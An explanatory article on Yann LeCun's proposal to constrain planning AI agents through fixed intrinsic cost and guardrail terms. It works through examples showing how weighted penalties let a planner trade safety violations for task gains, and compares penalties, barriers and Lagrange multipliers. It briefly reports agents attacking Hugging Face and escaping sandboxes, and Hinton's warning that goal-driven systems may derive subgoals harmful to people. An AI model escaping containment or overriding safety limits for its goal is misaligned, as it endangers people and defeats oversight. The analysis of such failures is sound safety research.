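# Intrinsic cost modules: constraining an AI agent through a built-in cost, and specifying the constraint

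## Agents that plan by minimising a cost

An intrinsic cost module is a fixed part of an artificial agent that assigns a number to the agent's current situation and to each situation the agent predicts. Bad situations, such as a collision, a flat battery or a person in the path of a moving arm, get high numbers. The agent chooses actions that keep the number low, so whoever writes the module has some influence over what the agent does, whatever task someone later gives it. Training does not change the module, which makes it a natural place to put safety rules, but people disagree about whether rules put there would constrain the agent.

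The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. He argues that an agent built around an intrinsic cost module would be controllable by design. Judging that claim requires a few terms from control engineering and machine learning.

### The parts of a planning agent

Take a household robot with one arm, and suppose somebody in the living room has asked it for a glass of water.

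The *state* is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including where the glass stands, how full the battery is, and whether a child is sitting on the floor by the sink. The robot cannot observe the state directly. A trained network turns signals from its cameras and joint sensors into a *latent state*, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that summarises the scene. None of these numbers is labelled "child". Information about the child, if the list keeps any, is probably spread over many of the numbers, and anyone who wants a rule about children has to recover it from them.

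A *world model* is a learned function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, summarise it as "state, action, next state". Given the latent state of the kitchen and the command "gripper ten centimetres left", the model returns a latent state with the gripper closer to the glass. By feeding each predicted state back in with the next command, the robot can forecast the results of a whole sequence of movements before making any of them. LeCun wants these forecasts to leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the ripples on the water, while keeping the position of the glass. That is sensible, but it has a drawback for safety, since a cost computed from the latent state can only penalise what that state retains.

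A *cost* is a number that rises as the state gets worse. For the errand, it might be the distance in metres between the glass and the person who asked for it. That distance is a task term, the part of the cost that measures how far the agent is from its current goal. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, people usually talk about *reward* instead. Reward is the negative of cost, so the plan with the lowest total cost also has the highest total reward. If the glass is three metres away, for example, the cost is 3 and the reward is −3.

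Planning then becomes a search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. The robot can't try every sequence, because ten possible movements at each of twenty steps give a hundred billion billion of them. The planner can instead use the *gradient*, the rate at which the cost changes when an action changes slightly. If moving the arm a tenth of a metre per second slower lowers the predicted cost by 0.3, the planner slows the arm a little, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until no small change lowers the cost further.

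A cost is *differentiable* if it has a usable gradient. The distance from gripper to glass qualifies because it changes with each centimetre the gripper moves towards the glass. A cost of one if the glass breaks and zero if it doesn't is useless for this purpose, because a slightly different grip almost never changes the value, so the gradient is zero until the glass breaks. It would have to be replaced with a graded cost, such as the grip force in excess of what the glass can bear. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard, also lists several kinds of graph and tree search as alternatives to gradients. But a planner that can use gradients handles long sequences of continuous movements far better, and LeCun assumes gradients throughout his architecture.

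*Model-predictive control* means planning several steps ahead, carrying out the first action, then planning again. The robot plans twenty movements, makes the first, takes new images and plans twenty more. If the child walks in after the first movement, the second plan starts with the child in the kitchen. Frequent replanning corrects many prediction errors before they accumulate, but it doesn't correct an error in the cost, because every new plan uses the same cost.

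### Preferences, constraints and specifications

Suppose the robot has to carry a kitchen knife. Its designer could give it a preference for keeping the blade away from people, the further the better, which it would weigh against everything else in the cost. The designer could instead impose a constraint that the blade never comes within a metre of anybody, which no gain elsewhere would justify breaking.

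The difference between a cost and a constraint matters when the fastest route is not the safest. Suppose the short route takes 10 seconds and passes half a metre from the child, while the long one takes 40 seconds and keeps well clear. If each second adds 1 to the total cost and the close pass adds 20, the short route totals 30 and the long one 40, so the robot takes the short route. If the close pass adds 50 instead, the short route totals 60 and the robot takes the long one. Whether it keeps clear of the child therefore depends on somebody having set the penalty high enough for this kitchen and this errand. Under the constraint, the robot can't take the short route however much time it would save, and if there is no other route, it stays where it is and doesn't deliver the knife.

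A constraint in this sense is an intention, and the *specification* is the formal statement of it, such as "at every predicted step, the distance between the blade and the nearest detected person is at least one metre". A robot can satisfy this specification and still cut somebody, for example if its camera fails to detect them. The specification also forbids the robot to hand the knife to the cook who asked for it. It doesn't define how to treat uncertainty either. If there is a one in ten chance that the child runs in through the door, it is unclear whether the robot must keep the one-metre distance in that future too, or only on average. LeCun notes that an agent can plan for the worst case or for the average case, and the choice can affect which route the robot takes.

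### From optimal control to AMI Labs

Little of this machinery is new, as LeCun acknowledges. Engineers working in optimal control have long steered machines by minimising a written cost over time. In February 2022 Meta AI, then LeCun's employer, previewed his architecture in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, which presents the proposal as a regrouping of ideas from optimal control, cognitive science, neuroscience and older AI. It likens the planning procedure to model-predictive control. LeCun's later Harvard lecture went further and described the procedure as "identical to Model Predictive Control".

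A control engineer typically writes the model as equations of motion and knows which variable is the position of the blade. LeCun instead wants the machine to learn its world model, largely from video, in a representation that nobody has chosen by hand. This should let the method work in kitchens and streets, for which no one has the equations, but it also removes the named variables that an engineer would normally use to specify a limit.

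The other root is psychology. Hunger and pain are innate drives: an animal doesn't have to learn to mind them. Psychologists speak of intrinsic motivation where an activity, such as play or exploration, is its own reward. Meta AI quotes LeCun as placing both in the cost module: "This is where basic behavioral drives and intrinsic motivations reside". Curiosity is his favourite case. Infants of about eight months, he tells Manyika, systematically throw toys from a highchair and watch them fall, and a machine should likewise try actions whose outcome it can't predict with confidence. (One sees why a robot with that drive and a knife would need some other drives as well.)

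The cost module in the 2022 design outputs a single number, which Meta AI describes as the agent's "discomfort". One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is "hard-wired and immutable (not trainable)" and covers things like damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour. The other part, the critic, is trained to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. The full position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, followed later that year. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, LeCun called it "sort-of, a working document" and said he had posted it to collect comments. He said that one commenter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, claimed to have invented basically all of it in 1991, which LeCun disputes.

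LeCun gave safety more prominence in the talks that followed. In the subtitle of *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) promises machines that learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". In the Harvard version of March 2024, the agent's objective combines a task term with guardrail terms, defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The agent applies the guardrail terms to every state along the predicted path, not just the last one. A plan in which a robot brings a glass to the table but knocks over a child on the way would therefore be penalised for the collision.

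There is some evidence that the planning half works. V-JEPA 2, a world model from June 2025 (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*), learned first from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Its developers gave it goals as images and used it to plan the movements of robot arms in two laboratories. The arms picked up and placed objects without any training data from those rooms. These experiments tested reaching goals, so they leave open how well a guardrail term would constrain such a system.

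LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, a Paris company that plans to turn the programme into products. According to Observer, it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion and is aiming at industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. In a statement quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, the company says its systems will be "controllable and safe". LeCun gave no definite date for the first world model, according to the same article.

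### What LeCun claims for the design

LeCun's slogan is that such systems are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". It appears on the 2024 slides, and he repeated it in Paris in February 2025, in the talk that Language Log transcribes. A large language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, gets its good behaviour from training. People rate its answers, and training adjusts the model until the kinds of answers they approve of score higher. An objective-driven agent would instead work out each action afresh by minimising a cost whose safety terms are not trained.

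LeCun put the claim most plainly in August 2025, in reply to Hinton. Hinton had suggested that developers give AI "maternal instincts", so that a more intelligent machine would look after people as a mother does her child (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). LeCun answered on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea. He wrote that developers should hardwire AI systems so that they can only act towards the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails", and that the hardwired objectives would be "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans" (quoted in TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*).

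In mathematics, "subject to" introduces a constraint. The Harvard slides instead describe an agent that finds the actions which minimise "the objectives", including the guardrail terms, and in the 2022 design, breaking a rule and wasting energy both add to the same single number. An immutable term of this kind is a fixed penalty, and even if the penalty is very high, the agent can still break the rule. The comparison with instinct doesn't settle the matter either, since people go on diets even though hunger is about as hardwired as anything in an animal.

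Some of the examples in the post would also be hard to turn into measurable costs. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists submission to humans and empathy, then humbler rules such as "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm near people, "especially if you're holding a kitchen knife". The rule about running people over reads like a constraint, and one can imagine the sensor readings behind it. The word "especially" makes the knife rule at least partly a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide what distance counts as near. Empathy has no obvious quantity to measure, a gap on which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has pressed LeCun hard. LeCun observes that the parental instinct also leads people and other animals to care for the helpless young of other species. He offers this as an encouraging side effect, but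 it is also a case of a hardwired objective producing behaviour well outside its original purpose.

LeCun's statements in 2026 are confident but add little detail. LeCun and Manyika discuss planning towards a target state at some length without mentioning guardrail terms. LeCun predicts there that even if machines outdo people at research, "we will still be their boss", but he doesn't describe a mechanism that would ensure this. In October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents with rogue agents didn't worry him. These included the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed bad oversight and leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them.

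This isn't evidence for the intrinsic cost, since the agents weren't built on LeCun's design. If he is right about them, they show how agents pursue a task when their limits are poor. Hinton had described much the same thing a few days earlier in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He says that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", and warns that such a system may derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of people. The two men seem to agree that a goal without good limits is dangerous, though LeCun regards the limits as ordinary engineering.

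He made the same point again in Seoul on 12 October. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the 2024 slides that language models "are not controllable".

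LeCun made the aircraft comparison some years ago in a more modest form than the slogan. In remarks collected in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he expects safety to come from "iterative refinement", as it did with cars and jetliners, and says that until there is a "semi credible design" the whole debate is about "the sex of angels". On this reading, engineers can write the rules into the intrinsic cost, but they would still have to find out by trial which rules work.

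How useful that place is for a constraint depends on three questions. The first is whether a guardrail term rules out the forbidden act or only raises its cost. The second is whether anyone can write the wanted constraint in a form that a planner can use, which is easy for keeping a metre from the blade and hard for empathy. The third is whether the term still works under optimisation and learning. The planner will choose any state to which the formula assigns a low cost, including states the formula gets wrong, and the perception system, world model and critic all keep changing after the term is written.

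## How the cost module steers planning

Whether a guardrail term rules out an act or only raises its cost depends on how the agent combines that term with the rest of its cost. In LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (OpenReview, 2022), the agent adds the terms together.

### The cost as a weighted sum

The paper defines the cost with three equations:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

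IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s), with i running from 1 to k

TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s), with j running from 1 to l

Here s is a present or predicted latent state, and C(s) is a single number for the agent's discomfort, which the paper also calls its energy. The intrinsic cost IC(s) has k fixed terms ICᵢ(s), one of which might be heat. The critic's contribution TC(s) is a forecast of future intrinsic cost and has l trained terms TCⱼ(s). The configurator can change the weights uᵢ and vⱼ from task to task, but the functions ICᵢ stay as the designer wrote them.

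Suppose the robot fetching the glass reaches past a hot stove. The heat term is 4 with a weight of 2, the battery term is 1 with a weight of 1, and the critic adds 3, for a total of 8 + 1 + 3 = 12. LeCun allows negative values for pleasant states, so a curiosity term might contribute −6 because the robot has never seen this stove. The total drops to 6, and the planner now chooses the stove over a cool, familiar corner with a cost of 7. The equations don't distinguish safety terms, such as heat, from optional ones, such as curiosity.

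These equations have no separate term for the errand. The configurator can direct the critic towards a subgoal, such as grasping the glass, so the critic both measures progress and estimates what will happen after the plan ends.

LeCun suggests many intrinsic cost terms, many of them about the robot's own body. The cost rises when the robot is overloaded by external forces, is in dangerous electrical, chemical or thermal surroundings, uses too much power, has a low battery or wields a dangerous tool. Other terms push the robot to learn. A legged robot gets a low cost for standing up, and any robot might get one for meeting a new situation or visibly affecting the world. The social terms lower the cost when the robot is in human company, receives praise or perceives joy in people nearby, and raise it when people are in pain.

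The list is rather weak as a set of safety rules. A force sensor in the robot's arm protects the arm from overload, but the arm may injure a child's hand without being overloaded. The term for dangerous tools comes closer to protecting people, but it penalises holding a knife at all, so a robot that has to chop onions needs a task cost large enough to outweigh that penalty. The term for human pain penalises the right thing, but pain is as hard to measure as empathy.

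LeCun gives an engineering reason for using costs instead of programming a behaviour for each situation. Unexpected conditions may make a programmed behaviour useless, but an agent with an objective can look for another way to satisfy it. He wants the intrinsic cost terms to be immutable because he fears that learning would otherwise let the agent's behaviour collapse or drift.

### One planning cycle

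LeCun divides planning into seven steps. For the robot and the glass of water they would go as follows.

1. **Perceive.** The perception module turns the camera images, x, into a latent state s[0]. The cost module computes the cost of that state and stores it.
2. **Propose.** The actor, the module that chooses actions, suggests a sequence a[0], a[1] and so on up to the planning horizon T. The reactive policy can supply this first draft.
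3. **Predict.** The world model computes s[1] from s[0] and a[0], then s[2] from s[1] and a[1], until it reaches s[T].
4. **Add up.** The cost module scores every predicted state, and the total is F(x) = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. **Improve.** The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times before the robot moves at all.
6. **Act.** The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again with new images.
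7. **Store.** The memory keeps the states together with their costs, as material for training the critic.

The intrinsic cost influences the robot's movement only through steps 4 and 5, where it acts on predictions. If the world model fails to predict that the elbow will hit the child, the guardrail term scores a future without a collision and adds nothing to the cost. The architecture has a quick mode in which the reactive policy chooses the action by itself. The cost module still scores the present state in that mode, but the score does not affect the choice.

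### From the cost back to the actions

Step 5 works best with gradients. For example, suppose a gripper slides along a rail towards a glass two metres away. The state is the gripper's position, the world model adds each movement to the position, and the cost is the square of the remaining distance. The first draft of the plan has two movements of half a metre each. The predicted positions are 0.5 and 1, the costs are 2.25 and 1, and the total is 3.25.

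At the first position, the cost changes by −3 for each metre further along the rail, and at the second by −2. The second movement shifts only the second position, so its gradient is −2. The first movement shifts both positions, so its gradient is −3 − 2 = −5. If the planner changes each movement by a tenth of its gradient, in the direction that lowers the cost, the movements become 1 metre and 0.7 metres. The total falls from 3.25 to 1.09. In general, for two steps:

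∂F/∂a[0] = ∂C/∂s[1] · ∂s[1]/∂a[0] + ∂C/∂s[2] · ∂s[2]/∂s[1] · ∂s[1]/∂a[0]

Each factor is the rate at which one quantity changes with another. The factors with C on top come from the cost module, and the others come from the world model. On the rail, the world model's factors are all 1, so they didn't appear. In LeCun's agent, they come from a large trained network. If that network mispredicts which movements lead to bad states, the gradient can point the planner the wrong way even when a guardrail term correctly identifies those states as bad.

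The agent can't get this gradient from the real world, because the real world isn't differentiable. Without a world model, it would have to try slightly different actions and compare the results, which LeCun calls slow and potentially dangerous.

In *World Models*, slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) traces the gradient calculation to the Kelley-Bryson procedure of 1962 and describes planning as "a Lagrangian optimization problem". A Lagrangian is a standard device for minimising a quantity under constraints. The constraint in this procedure is that each state has to follow from the previous one according to the model. The guardrail terms are part of the quantity that the planner minimises, rather than constraints on it.

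Gradients fail where the cost has jumps. A guardrail cost that is 1 if the blade is within a metre of somebody and 0 otherwise has the same flaw as the all-or-nothing cost for a broken glass. Some actions are also discrete. LeCun gives the example of a car at a fork, where the wheel angle varies smoothly but the choice between left and right doesn't. He proposes falling back on older search methods in such cases.

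Tree search tries different first actions, then different second actions after each, and prunes branches that look bad. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from game-playing programs, uses sampled continuations to decide which branches to explore further. Simulated annealing changes a plan at random and usually keeps the change if the cost falls, but sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. All three methods can handle a guardrail with a jump because they only need its value.

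Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and records the lowest remaining cost from each state. It requires the total cost to be a sum over steps. With 1,000 possible positions, ten actions and twenty steps, it needs about 200,000 evaluations, a tiny fraction of the number of possible sequences. But a latent state of 300 numbers with only ten levels each has 10³⁰⁰ possible values, too many to evaluate this way. LeCun would like training to produce representations in which discrete choices have a smooth approximation, so that gradients can be used. He concedes that the optimisation "may be very difficult in practice".

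### Task terms and guardrail terms

The guardrail got a place of its own only gradually. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, slides from almost three months before the paper, already has the intrinsic cost, the critic and the planning cycle, but no separate guardrail term. The paper refers to "cost terms that implement safety guardrails" in its discussion of the configurator. By July 2023, LeCun's MIT slides have separate task and guardrail terms, and in their diagram the task cost applies only to the final predicted state. The slides give no formula, but with the weights of the 2022 paper the diagram amounts to this:

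total = task weight × task cost + guardrail weight × sum of the guardrail costs

Suppose the robot can take one of two routes. Route A goes through the kitchen, close to the child, and has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 3. Route B is the longer way through the hall and has a task cost of 9 and a guardrail cost of 0.

| Task weight | Guardrail weight | Total for A | Total for B | The agent takes |
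|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 9 + 0 = 9 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 9 + 0 = 9 | B |
| 2 | 3 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 18 + 0 = 18 | A |

Raising the guardrail weight to 3 sends the robot through the hall. Doubling the task weight then sends it back through the kitchen, even though the guardrail term and its weight are unchanged. The choice of route depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Before weighting, route A (the kitchen) has a task cost 7 lower than route B (the hall) and a guardrail cost 3 higher, so the agent takes B only if the guardrail weight is more than 7/3 of the task weight. A longer detour would require a higher ratio.

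Adding up the guardrail costs over the predicted steps can favour moving quickly near people. If each step within a metre of the child adds 3 to the total, a slow pass that takes three steps adds 9 and a dash that takes one step adds 3. The planner will dash unless another term penalises speed near people. The planner also scores only the predicted states, so if these are half a second apart, an arm moving at two metres a second travels a metre between them that no guardrail term scores.

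LeCun's more recent slides still treat guardrails sometimes as costs and sometimes as constraints. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, the slides of a New York University seminar, LeCun (2025) repeats the earlier design on one slide. The next slide adapts the diagram to planning physics experiments and replaces the guardrail box with a stronger notion, "Constraints: that the trajectory must satisfy". The Brown slides of April 2026 describe the agent as accomplishing its task "subject to safety guardrails", but their diagrams still show guardrail costs. They also present DINO-WM, a working robot planner whose diagram has a distance to the target state but no guardrail.

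The MIT slides extend the scheme to chatbots. The planner uses gradients to find a latent summary of the answer, minimising a task cost and three guardrail costs, and a language model then turns the summary into words. LeCun mentions that the guardrails could cover factuality, toxicity and style, and claims that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". At best, a successful search guarantees that the summary has a low total cost. The guardrails never score the text the user reads, which the language model writes afterwards.

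### Guardrails on every level of a plan

LeCun's agent is meant to plan at more than one level of detail, as people do when they plan a journey. His slides give the example of a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The upper level plans with coarse states such as "at NYU", and its task cost is the distance to Paris. Its plan first takes the traveller to an airport, and this predicted state becomes the lower level's goal. The lower level's cost is the distance to the airport, and its actions are going down to the street and taking a taxi. The 2022 paper describes an upper-level action as a condition that the lower level has to meet, with a cost module that measures how far the lower-level state is from meeting it.

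In the paper's diagram of this hierarchy, the costs measure only progress towards goals and subgoals. The later slides add guardrail costs at both levels, which, according to LeCun's Harvard slides, "ensure safety at every level". The two levels would need different rules, since the upper one deliberately leaves out detail. Its state "at the airport" doesn't include pedestrians, so a rule about pedestrians has to apply at the lower level. A rule about which countries the traveller may enter belongs at the upper level, because the lower level deals with details such as the taxi.

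The upper level can set a subgoal that the lower level can't reach safely. Suppose it picks a flight that leaves in forty minutes, and the airport is an hour away at the legal speed. The lower level's guardrail against speeding still applies, but missing the flight now carries a large subtask cost. Whether the agent speeds depends on how the two costs are weighted, as in the kitchen example.

LeCun calls this kind of top-down planning "greedy" and says it would be better to optimise all levels together. The agent could then weigh the cost of speeding when it chooses a flight, and might book a later one. But he calls hierarchical planning largely unsolved, and leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals. According to the Harvard slides, his group was working in 2024 on a hierarchical model for toy planning problems.

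### The average case and the worst case

So far each plan has led to a single future. To allow for several, LeCun gives the world model an extra input, a *latent variable*. It stands for whatever the present state leaves undetermined, such as whether the child gets up, and each value produces a different prediction. With two possible values at each of twenty steps, there are more than a million futures, so the planner has to prune them or consider only a sample.

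The paper proposes minimising the average cost over these futures, or a combination of the average and the variance, which measures how widely the costs spread around the average. The later slides offer a choice between the average case and the worst case. In the two-route example, with both weights at 1, the guardrail cost of 3 for route A could be an average. The child would have a one in ten chance of running in front of the robot, at a guardrail cost of 30, and otherwise the guardrail cost would be 0.

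If the planner compares average costs, A still costs 5 and B costs 9, so the robot goes through the kitchen. If it compares worst cases, A costs 32 and the robot takes the hall. The planner can also add a fraction of the variance to the average. The variance of A's cost is 81, so adding a tenth of it gives 13.1 for A and sends the robot through the hall, while adding a hundredth gives 5.81 and sends it through the kitchen. The designer has to choose this fraction, and the child's safety depends on it too.

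Sampling adds a risk independent of the weights. If the planner draws ten futures for route A, there is about a 35 per cent chance that the child stays put in all of them. The planner then scores the kitchen as if it were empty, and even the worst case in its sample is harmless.

Planning for the worst case can produce an incautious plan, depending on which futures the world model includes. If the model also includes a tiny chance that the child runs into the hall, the worst case for B is 9 + 30 = 39, against 32 for A, so the planner chooses A and takes the robot through the kitchen, past the child.

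## When a cost term works as a constraint

As the two routes showed, a weighted sum adds a penalty for each violation, so the planner accepts a violation whenever it lowers the task cost by more than the penalty.

Suppose a self-driving delivery van has a target speed of 10 metres per second in a zone with a limit of 6. Its task cost is (v − 10)², where v is its speed. Without a guardrail, the van drives at 10. The designer wants it to drive at 6, where the task cost is 16.

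### Squared and linear penalties

An obvious guardrail term is the square of the excess speed, w(v − 6)², which applies only above the limit. The planner then minimises (v − 10)² + w(v − 6)², and setting the gradient to zero gives

v = (10 + 6w) / (1 + w)

The van drives at 8 metres per second with a weight of 1, at 6.4 with a weight of 9 and at 6.04 with a weight of 99. No finite weight brings it down to 6. At exactly 6, the task cost still falls at a rate of 8 for each extra metre per second, while the slope of the squared penalty is zero, so speeding slightly lowers the task cost by more than it raises the penalty. A designer who knows the target speed can compensate by replacing the 6 in the penalty with 5.9, and the van then drives at exactly 6 with a weight of 40. But if the target is 20, the same formula gives 6.24.

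A linear penalty of w(v − 6) above the limit rises by w for each extra unit of speed. With a weight of 4, the van drives at a speed of 8. At a weight of 8, the penalty offsets any gain from driving faster than 6, so the van drives at exactly 6, and raising the weight further doesn't change its speed. The weight of 8 is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the speed limit, which economists call the shadow price. It is the smallest penalty per unit of violation that reproduces the hard constraint.

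Now suppose somebody changes the target to 20. At the limit of 6, the task cost (v − 20)² falls at a rate of 28 for each extra metre per second, so the guardrail term needs a weight of at least 28 to keep the van at 6. With the weight still at 8, the van speeds up to 16. The guardrail term no longer works as a constraint, even though only the task has changed.

This is a problem for an intrinsic cost, because the designer fixes it before anyone knows the tasks. Setting a very large weight, such as a million, causes trouble for a planner that uses gradients. Just below the limit the gradient is −8, and just above it is nearly a million. If each step changes the planned speed by a hundredth of the gradient, one step overshoots the limit by 0.08 metres per second and the next cuts the speed by almost 10,000. Much smaller steps would avoid this, but they would make progress very slow everywhere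 else.

The designer could instead cap the slope of the task term. If the task cost were 5 for each metre per second below the target, a guardrail weight just above 5 would be enough for a target of 10, 20 or 200 metres per second. This would also require a configurator that, unlike LeCun's, can't raise the task weight or lower the guardrail weight.

Even a capped slope doesn't help when the agent chooses between separate routes. The robot with the knife saves 30 seconds by taking the short route, and each second has a cost of 1. If that route passes half a metre from the child, it breaks the one-metre rule by half a metre, so the linear weight has to exceed 60 per metre to rule it out. If it passes at 90 centimetres, the violation is a tenth of a metre and the weight has to exceed 300. At 99 centimetres, the weight has to exceed 3,000. A fixed penalty of 31 for any violation would work in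 all three cases, but it has the jump that makes gradients useless.

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compared linear penalties with hard constraints in simulated heating and ventilation systems. Every five minutes, the controller predicted the temperature that each possible setting would produce, then chose settings that kept energy use and carbon emissions low. One version could only choose settings that it predicted would keep every room within its comfort band. The other could choose any setting, but its objective included a linear penalty for temperatures outside the band. Both versions used the same model and solver.

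On the 30 training scenarios, which combined six buildings with five climates, penalty weights of 10,000 and 100,000 matched the hard constraint to within 0.2 per cent. At 3,000 the loss of comfort was about six times as large, with 3 per cent less energy and carbon. At 1,000 the controller more or less ignored the comfort band. These results are what the theory predicts. On 48 buildings not used to choose the weight, the weight of 10,000, the best one in training, scored 3.9 per cent worse than the hard constraint overall and 11.6 per cent worse in Phoenix, though it did as well as the constraint in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. The shadow price varies with the building and the climate, much as it varies with the van's target. The weight of 100,000 still matched the constraint on these buildings, so a large safety margin did transfer.

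The experiment used one simulator and planned only one step ahead. The hard constraint applied to predicted temperatures, so a room could still get too cold if the prediction was wrong.

### Charging for the excess or for the whole quantity

The penalties so far apply only to speed above the limit. A designer could instead penalize all speed, at 8 for each metre per second. The van again drives at 6, but now a weight that is too high also does harm. At a weight of 12 the van slows to 4, and at 28, the weight that a target of 20 requires, a van with a target of 10 doesn't move.

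Terms of this kind are common in neural network training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using them for non-negotiable requirements, and give a small example in which no weight works. The task is to choose an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the best choice is 30 degrees. If we instead minimise the weighted sum cos x + c sin x, any weight c below 1 gives 90 degrees, where the sine is twice the limit. Any weight above 1 gives 0 degrees, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. The curve of the weighted sum bulges upwards in the middle, so its lowest point is always at one end.

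Penalizing only the excess over 0.5 makes the constraint hold in the example, provided the weight is above about 1.73. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. The Lagrange multiplier at 30 degrees is only 0.58, a third of the required weight. A weight that size deters small violations, but a planner could still do better by making a large one. A learned world model can easily produce cost curves with similar bulges, so even a designer who knew the multiplier for a task couldn't rely on it.

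### Barrier terms

A *barrier* is a cost that rises without bound as a plan approaches the limit from the permitted side. The usual choice for the speed limit would be −μ log(6 − v), where μ is a small positive weight. The van then always drives below 6. Its speed is 5 when μ is 10, 5.9 when μ is 0.82, and 5.99 when μ is about 0.08. If the target changes to 20 while μ stays at 0.82, the speed rises only to 5.97. No finite gain on the task can outweigh an infinite cost, so of all the fixed terms that one could add to LeCun's sum, a barrier comes closest to a constraint. (Control barrier functions, despite the name, are conditions on how fast a system may approach a limit.)

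A logarithmic barrier has no value above the limit, so the planner has to start from a plan that already complies. If the van enters the zone at 8 metres per second, the planner can't use the barrier to work out how to improve. Engineers can replace the barrier with a steep ordinary penalty near and beyond the limit, but then the penalty for a violation is finite again.

Uncertainty causes a different problem, because a plan with any chance of breaking the limit has an infinite average cost. A one-in-a-million chance then scores the same as a one-in-two chance, so a planner that can't completely rule out an accident has no way to choose between plans.

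### Multipliers that adjust themselves

Instead of guessing the price, one can let an algorithm find it. In the van's case, the planner minimises (v − 10)² + λ(v − 6), where λ is the current price of speed. After each round the algorithm updates the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(v − 6))

Here η is a step size, which sets how fast λ changes. With η at 1 and λ starting at 0, the van's speed in successive rounds is 10, 8, 7 and 6.5, and λ climbs towards 8. The rule also lowers λ when the van drives below the limit, so if λ starts too high, it comes back down.

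If the target then jumps to 20, the speed goes to 16, 11, 8.5 and 7.25 in successive rounds as the multiplier climbs towards 28. Nobody has to know the new multiplier in advance, but a van that adjusts it while driving breaks the limit until the multiplier has caught up. An agent with a world model can run these rounds while planning and move only once the planned speed has settled. In LeCun's terms, the limit of 6 would then be immutable, while the multiplier could change.

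The basic rule can oscillate or fail to settle, and Ramirez and colleagues note that it doesn't converge in the cosine example unless something damps the updates. A standard remedy, the *augmented Lagrangian*, adds a squared penalty to the Lagrange multiplier term. With a squared penalty of weight 9, the van's speed is 6.4 in the first round, 6.04 in the second and 6.004 in the third. The squared penalty alone would need a weight of 999 to get as close to 6.

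*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) trains a reactive policy with an augmented Lagrangian and uses a planner to search for better action sequences. The planner keeps only sequences whose predicted safety cost is no higher than the average for sequences the policy proposes, and whose predicted reward is no lower. If it finds none, it uses the policy's sequences. This restricts the search directly, without a penalty weight, but the limit is relative to the policy, so if the policy is dangerous, an equally dangerous plan can be accepted.

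An adjustable penalty weight can also help a policy learn. Chen and colleagues trained reactive policies for their buildings with a fixed penalty about four times the shadow price, high enough that the best policy would stay within the comfort band. After three million simulated steps, these policies hadn't learned to stay within it. Policies trained with an adjustable weight reached the lowest overall loss of all the methods, but they lost about twelve times as much comfort as policies whose every action passed through a *projection*, which replaces the chosen action with the nearest one that a model predicts will comply. The projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start of training, although energy use and emissions got worse again late in training, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The ranking is tentative because they had only two runs per method at that length. The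 results do show that the right weight isn't enough if training never finds the best policy.

### A budget for safety costs

Reinforcement learning researchers usually write safety limits as a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard description of an agent that moves between states by taking actions, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second running total. In the notation of Latyshev and colleagues, the agent looks for the policy that does the following:

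maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E[Σₜ γ_cᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

R is the reward for the task, C is a safety cost that is never negative, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount factors γ and γ_c are slightly below 1 and make later steps count for less. The cost budget is d. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a budget with an electric car that has to reach a charging station without using more energy than its battery holds. The safety cost never enters the reward, so nobody has to decide how much reward would make up for a given amount of safety cost.

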